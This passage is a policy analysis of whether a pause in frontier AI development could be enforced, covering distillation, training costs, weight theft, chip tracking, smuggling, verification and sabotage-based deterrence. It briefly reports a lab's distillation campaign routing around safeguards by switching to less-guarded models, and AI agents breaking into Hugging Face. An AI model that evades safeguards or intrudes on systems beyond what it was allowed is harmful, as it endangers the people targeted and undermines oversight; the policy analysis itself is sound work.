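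Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, connects the companies that might pause to criminals who would never deal with them. A Chinese company distills an American model and publishes the weights of the new one, and a criminal downloads them. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to distilled models. Its experiments suggest that such a model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it was trained on contain little about either. If the American company pauses, the criminal may not notice until a later Chinese release is less capable than he had hoped. That could take a while, because the Chinese company can keep distilling the American models already on sale.

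Developers can interfere with distillation more directly. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic saw Zhipu's employees switch to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they considered both less well guarded. The safeguards therefore protected Fable but didn't deny Zhipu a source, so the weakest supplier matters here, as it does with DNA orders.

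### What a frontier model costs

Someone who ignores the pause and can't copy others' work must pay for everything himself. Epoch AI has estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) were used to train three models to which it gives nearly the same score for general ability. The last two columns below are rough illustrations that assume each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

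| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of renting chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 5½ months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million | 5 years |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | $690 million | 40 years |

Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and Ho thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Even so, Moonshot seems to have reached about OpenAI's level six months later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Eight million dollars is a lot for al-Qaeda, whose anthrax programme started with a few thousand, but a successful ransomware gang could raise it.

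The gang would still be far from having a frontier model. The table covers only the final training run, while AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments to decide what goes into it. A newcomer would make expensive mistakes that Moonshot had already learned to avoid. Moonshot may also have had help. Anthropic accuses it of collecting 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, so its low cost might not include work that Anthropic paid for.

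Malicious actors would also find it hard to hire researchers. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. A gang would have to compete with these salaries while asking people to risk prison. Al-Qaeda struggled to recruit even one competent microbiologist.

Rival companies and states have much more compute. But according to Ho, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. He expects the leading companies to have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars. Chinese companies can't easily match this while export controls limit their supply of chips, although they can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in.

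A rich state that obtained enough chips could close the gap in compute fairly quickly. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses as much power as a large power station produces, is 12 months. Finke recommends that members of an agreement be able to withdraw at four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead of a state outside it that has just acquired the chips and begun to build. That state would also need experienced researchers, so four months is closer to the minimum time it would take to catch up than to a forecast.

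### What the lag shows

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese companies have stayed several months behind throughout. Copying American companies would produce a steady lag like this, but so would having less compute, so the lag alone does not show that Chinese companies copy American ones or would stall without them.

Suppose that every company's effective compute, which combines the number of chips with the efficiency of its methods, grows twelvefold each year. A company with a tenth of the leader's effective compute will then reach each level of ability about 11 months after the leader if it copies nothing. If distillation triples its effective compute, it will trail by about six months. The measured lags are mostly closer to six months than to 11, which suggests that followers get some help. But a company without help would also trail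 by six months if effective compute grew a hundredfold each year.

We would see the difference between these companies only if the leader stopped, because the copier would then slow down as it approached the leader's last model. We can't tell from today's lag which kind a company is, and real companies are probably a mixture.

Ho found evidence on both sides. Followers have reproduced major advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. But they benefited partly from knowing that it could be done. If a leader stops publishing results, its rivals can no longer use them to judge which ideas are worth funding.

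On the other hand, DeepSeek has invented methods of its own, and leading companies learn from its published work. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which a company that merely copied would have little reason to do. The experiments suggest that these companies could continue without American models, though more slowly.

Better evidence could come from models that followers could not copy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public and has found no attempts to distil it. If open-weight models match it after the usual four to seven months, their developers probably depend less on copying than Anthropic claims. That result would still be ambiguous, because they could have copied GPT-5.5, which was on sale.

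Comparing skills might also help show whether followers depend on copying. If they do, they should lag most in the skills that leaders guard most closely, such as hacking. Open-weight models do trail further in hacking than in general ability on Epoch AI's measures. But Epoch AI found that they also trailed by about seven months in a test on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill nobody guards. The longer lag in hacking may therefore have nothing to do with safeguards.

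The most direct test would be for a follower to train the same model twice, once with a leader's answers and once without, and publish the difference. Researchers could also check whether lags lengthen after a leader blocks a distillation campaign, which would point to copying, or after a follower's supply of chips shrinks, which would point to compute. A full pause by the leaders would also answer the question, but too late to help decide whether to pause.

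### Stolen weights

A thief who obtained a model's weights would not need the training budget or months of copying a model's answers. The thief could run the model on their own hardware, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The key to an AI service that the ShinyHunters affiliates stole is much less valuable, and the company can cancel it, which it could not do with a stolen copy of a model.

In March 2023, about a week after Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers only, someone with access leaked the model's weights. The leak shows how easily weights can spread once one person with access is willing to share them. It is little evidence of how hard it would be to steal a closely guarded model, because no one had to break in and LLaMA was far from the frontier.

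A pause leaves thieves no stronger model to steal, and it can free staff to improve security, as Anthropic's six-week delay did. But it also makes the existing weights more valuable. In a fast race, a stolen model is out of date within months, whereas during a pause it would remain among the best in the world and the thief would have less need to hurry. A pause that didn't improve security could therefore increase the reward for theft.

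Theft of model weights matters most when the thief is a rival state. Its spies are better equipped than criminals, it has the chips to run a large model, and its engineers could build on the stolen weights. A successful theft would erase the leading developer's advantage in a day, and estimates of how slowly a follower progresses would no longer apply.

### What defenders would lose

Bill Gates argued that the good guys need strong AI to protect everyone else. Anthropic made this argument in more detail when it explained why it kept developing models that spies had just misused. It said the abilities that make Claude useful for breaking into computers also make it useful for finding weaknesses, detecting intruders and preparing for the next attack. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign.

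Attackers get the new models too. They can rent one by lying about their purpose, as GTG-1002 did, or wait a few months for an open-weight equivalent. Defenders gain a head start, which AISI describes as time to prepare, and the argument for continuing development depends on how well they use it.

Developers can lengthen that head start by choosing their customers. The case for this has grown stronger since Gates spoke in 2023. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected users and put stronger safeguards on Fable. It found no misuse of either kind of model up to August 2026, apart from one case of distillation. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the models were new, Anthropic had suspended access to some of them for several weeks, and skilled attackers may have gone unnoticed. If careful developers can keep giving defenders stronger models first, a pause would give up that advantage.

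Defenders may not always need the strongest model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model several months behind the frontier, to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

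An experiment by Epoch AI in October supports Papadatos. When programmers repair a weakness in the Firefox browser, the repair becomes public before users receive the update. Researchers gave such repairs to GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Better AI can help programmers find weaknesses faster, but each repair may also show attackers where to look while users are still exposed.

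If only the leading developers paused, defenders would keep their current tools while attackers' open-weight models kept improving. The defenders' head start would shrink, perhaps to nothing within a year. But they would also have more time to fix the flaws their tools can find before attackers had anything stronger. That extra time may be worth less than better AI to a large software company, which can fix its products in days, but it could be worth more to a hospital that takes months to update its computers and has nobody to operate a new model.

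## Whether verification and enforcement could bind those who refuse

A pause that only the leading developers honoured would let everyone else carry on. Most detailed proposals therefore rely on verification, in which governments check that others are keeping an agreement, and enforcement, in which they stop or punish breaches. The 2023 Brookings commentary doubted that either would work, because breaches would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower and the American government had neither the staff nor the technology to look for them.

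The commentary did not estimate how large a secret project could grow before somebody noticed it. Researchers have since tried to, and their results suggest that the Brookings author was right about small projects but wrong about the very large training runs that worried the signatories of the 2023 letter.

### Why proposals start with chips

AI progress depends on algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to count, but computing power comes from AI chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. With these companies' cooperation, governments could track every new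 AI chip from the factory to a known data centre, or halt production.

Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts day and night and give off so much heat that the building needs cooling equipment rarely seen on others of its size. Satellites can photograph that equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all of the few smaller ones. They warn that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

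Sales records help too. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could contain at most that many chips, but the gap isn't evidence that one exists. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI had located data centres holding just 15% of them, although it looked only for the largest sites.

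A few chips may be "readily accessible", as the Brookings author put it, but a hundred thousand are not.

### How low a limit inspectors could police

The most complete proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times as much compute to train. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

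Other proposals are more permissive. Of the four that Koopmanschap and Barten found with a fixed limit on training, one sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The choice of limit greatly affects how much a hidden cluster could do. Like the earlier estimate of training costs, the table below assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Could satellites pick out the site if nobody disguised it? |
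|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9½ months | 400 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 40 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | Usually |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | Yes |

Satellites could therefore help police a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what xAI used for Grok 4. They would help little against someone breaking MIRI's limit with a thousand chips, so the draft also relies on counting chips, searching records and encouraging informants.

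Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of compute at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, steering new chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing hidden chips. They expect the third to fail first. Inspectors can check each known chip however low the limit is, and can cut the power if they remain in doubt. But smaller hidden sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a disguised site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

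This kind of control could bind a reckless company, because the government already knows where it is and what chips it has. It could also bind a rival state that agrees to admit inspectors, but a state with a secret stock of chips might escape it. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the controls are technically possible. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, ordinary consumer chips, and what governments should do after finding a violation.

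### Smuggled chips

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of these ideas. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

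If all 140,000 chips were H100s and one developer had them in one place, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about three and a half months. In practice, the chips went to many buyers. They amount to less than 1% of the AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, so an illegal trade can matter a great deal to the buyer even when it is a tiny share of the market.

Prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors alleged that three people connected with an American server manufacturer had diverted servers to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of 2025. That sum would buy at most about 16,000 H100s. Neither quantity is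 enough for a frontier training run in a reasonable time, but 5,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in less than a week.

These cases show that governments can detect illegal sales, but not what share gets through. They are also an imperfect guide to a pause. Export controls apply when a chip is sold or shipped, and the seller often can't know where it ends up. The treaty proposals would track each chip for as long as it works. The Chinese government also has little reason to help the United States keep chips out of China. If it joined a pause, its own police would look for hidden chips, so smuggling is better evidence about a pause that China refuses than about one it helps to enforce.

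### When the same ability needs less compute

A compute limit that works today may not work for long as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train now. In two years, it will take a ninth as much (about 5.6 × 10²⁵) if efficiency improves threefold each year, or a thirty-sixth as much (about 1.4 × 10²⁵) if it improves sixfold each year.

The next table converts these figures into chips and money, again at $2 an hour for each chip.

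| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Chips for a six-month run | Cost of renting them | When 10,000 chips become enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 79,000 | $690 million | Never |
| 1.8 times | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 24,000 | $210 million | After 3½ years |
| 3 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 8,800 | $77 million | After about 2 years |
| 6 times | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 | $19 million | After just over 1 year |

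The threefold rate in MIRI's draft comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The data were consistent with halving times of five to 14 months, or gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about four times a year. Sixfold progress would be faster than these estimates, but it is a reasonable test of what might happen if AI systems sped up the research.

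The compute needed to train a model of a given capability can also fall suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimated that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A comparable discovery during a pause could make the compute limit ineffective with almost no warning.

As training requirements fall, more people could break a pause. A $690 million training run is within reach of the largest technology companies and rich states. Many more companies could afford $77 million, and a very successful criminal gang might manage $19 million. Inspectors would also have to consider more data centres, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI. One estimate puts the worldwide number at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

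The table probably understates the difficulty for a small group. Like the earlier cost estimates, it leaves out failed experiments and salaries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also cites work finding that some of the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a group with a few thousand chips would benefit less than the average rate suggests.

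### Restrictions on research

A limit on training compute therefore won't stop AI progress by itself, as Finke also points out. MIRI's draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. It would still allow specialised AI, such as software for self-driving cars.

Research is much harder to police than a large training run. Scher, one of the researchers behind the MIRI draft, cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size in the world, and calls such clusters "effectively undetectable".

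Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers trying to surpass the most advanced models eventually need more chips. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code of every large training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still discover a new method, but using it in a monitored data centre would risk exposure.

This is one of 28 measures that Scher lists, ranging from interviews and search warrants to software that monitors employees' computers. He considers three kinds of violator. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are known, mostly law-abiding and fairly easy to audit. Academics who continue their research out of conviction have few resources and would probably make slow progress, unless they discovered an entirely new approach. A secret government project with its own data centre is the hardest to detect,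 because it can keep inspectors out.

A ban could help even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, since most researchers and investors obey the law. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, then at 10% of the effort, threefold yearly progress would become a gain of about 12% a year. The dangerous ability in the example would still need 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years, and it would take about 19 years for ten thousand chips to be enough. This calculation is only illustrative, because Scher's guess is informal and the most determined researchers would be the most likely to continue, but it shows how much a pause depends on slowing research as well as limiting chips.

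AI systems may undermine that calculation by doing the research themselves. A secret project now needs both chips and skilled people, and skilled people are few enough to track. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands matter. Once AI can do their work, the project will need only chips. If Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, this may happen soon.

### Inspectors, sensors and informants

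Even an honest government will want proof that its rivals are keeping their promises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six separate ways to provide it, so that a violator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. The three technical methods are security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. Inspectors could use them to check an owner's account of a data centre's activity, for instance by repeating part of a declared training run and comparing the results. The other three methods rely on people and are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

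Baker and colleagues concede that people could probably get around the technical verification methods until engineers do much more work on them. Many of the devices don't exist yet. Methods that rely on people are available now, but their success depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. The proposal also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It would suit a company or state that has accepted inspection, but only intelligence agencies and perhaps a whistleblower would be of much use against one that has refused.

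Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the most likely ways to expose a secret project. He suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft also offers asylum to informants and their families.

Exposing the Soviet biological weapons programme took years despite its huge workforce, which is a warning against relying on informants. An AI project could move much faster with far fewer staff, and if AI systems did most of the research, even fewer people could report it.

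### When a state refuses openly

Inspections cover only states that have agreed to them. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition proposed in its draft would therefore pressure states that did not join.

Under the draft agreement, members would first deny holdouts AI chips, chipmaking machines, and access to computing power abroad. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. Given credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. These would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state would publicly explain its purpose and say what would make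 it stop.

The draft's precedents include the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. According to its commentary, precedents show only that governments can take such steps, not that the steps will work. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The coalition could use force against a weaker state, but the threat would not be credible against a large nuclear power. If China or the United States refused to stop, an attack might start the kind of war the agreement was supposed to make less likely.

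Under MIRI's draft, a surprise inspection would need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union had similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them all the information the coalition collects. But they might still learn of a violation without being able to prove it to anyone else.

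A member might also leave. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Finke proposes only four months' notice and warns that states may break an agreement that takes away too much of their autonomy. He also assumes that members cannot shut down each other's data centres, which would leave damage to their reputations as the main deterrent to cheating. That would matter to a state that trades with the other members, but much less to one already isolated.

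### Threatening a rival's project

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes it, the United States and China would each limit dangerous AI development at home and threaten to sabotage the other's development if it went too far. China wouldn't have to agree to anything, which addresses Schmidt's 2023 objection that a pause would benefit China.

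The threat could work only if each side knew which activities would provoke an attack, could see whether the other was engaged in them, and believed the other was able and willing to act. MIRI doubts that the boundaries would be clear enough or the threats credible. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that Hendrycks and his colleagues underestimated the difficulty of observation. Spies may see a data centre from above without knowing how capable the model inside is. Depending on how readily they raise the alarm, they may miss a dangerous project or cause an attack on a harmless one.

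Sabotage may also stop working. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that each attack might use up a method and prompt the victim to improve its defences, until no methods were left. It also notes that past sabotage mostly took place in wartime, and that bombing a data centre would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. If hacking no longer worked, the only remaining threat would be missiles, a situation *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable. It concludes that deterrence might slow the most advanced projects for a while but probably would not stop them permanently, because better hardware and algorithms would keep making the work easier.

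Supporters of threatening sabotage reply that the alternative is worse. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that such a threat is "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", since the coercive state is the one trying to dominate everyone else with superintelligence. It adds that norms can change, as they did when governments came to accept nuclear deterrence. That may be so, but a threat is most dangerous while the two sides still disagree about what would justify carrying it out.

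Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to deter a rival state with a large, visible project that it doesn't want to lose. It can do little against a project nobody has found, and even less against a terrorist group, which has no data centre to attack and may welcome the violence.

### The reach of chip controls

Chip controls affect criminals and terrorists mainly by limiting which new models companies can train. They do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. MIRI's team argues that the world should stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because once such a model exists, governments would have to control everyday use as well as training. Other safeguards, such as screening DNA orders, are more likely to help against misuse of existing models.

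If Bill Gates meant in 2023 that nothing could restrain the "bad guys", he was too pessimistic. Governments can make it very hard for a gang to train a frontier model in secret, at least for now, but they can do much less to stop a gang from running last year's model on a few rented computers.

### The price of stricter checks

Measures that would catch more violators would also intrude on more innocent people. Scher warns that governments could use them to suppress political opponents and legitimate research. The measures he lists include lie detector tests, though scientists have not shown that these are reliable for screening staff. Baker and colleagues add that inspections could leak trade secrets and concentrate information and power. They recommend devices that report only whether a rule has been broken, and would require several parties to approve any chip shutdown.

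MIRI's draft accepts that an authoritarian government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. It argues that uncontrolled development could be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it, but if it is far off or impossible, people would be surveilled for little benefit. The Brookings author also expected a US ban on training to be challenged in court, partly on free-speech grounds, and a ban on research would probably face stronger challenges.

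Enforcement would burden more people as training became more efficient. Monitoring a few hundred large data centres mainly affects companies, but monitoring research would extend to tens of thousands of researchers. If a dangerous model could eventually be trained on home computers, governments would have to monitor almost everyone or give up enforcing the limit. MIRI's team doubts that such monitoring is possible and thinks it would be wrong in any case. This is its main reason for wanting to restrict research while training such a model still requires a data centre.
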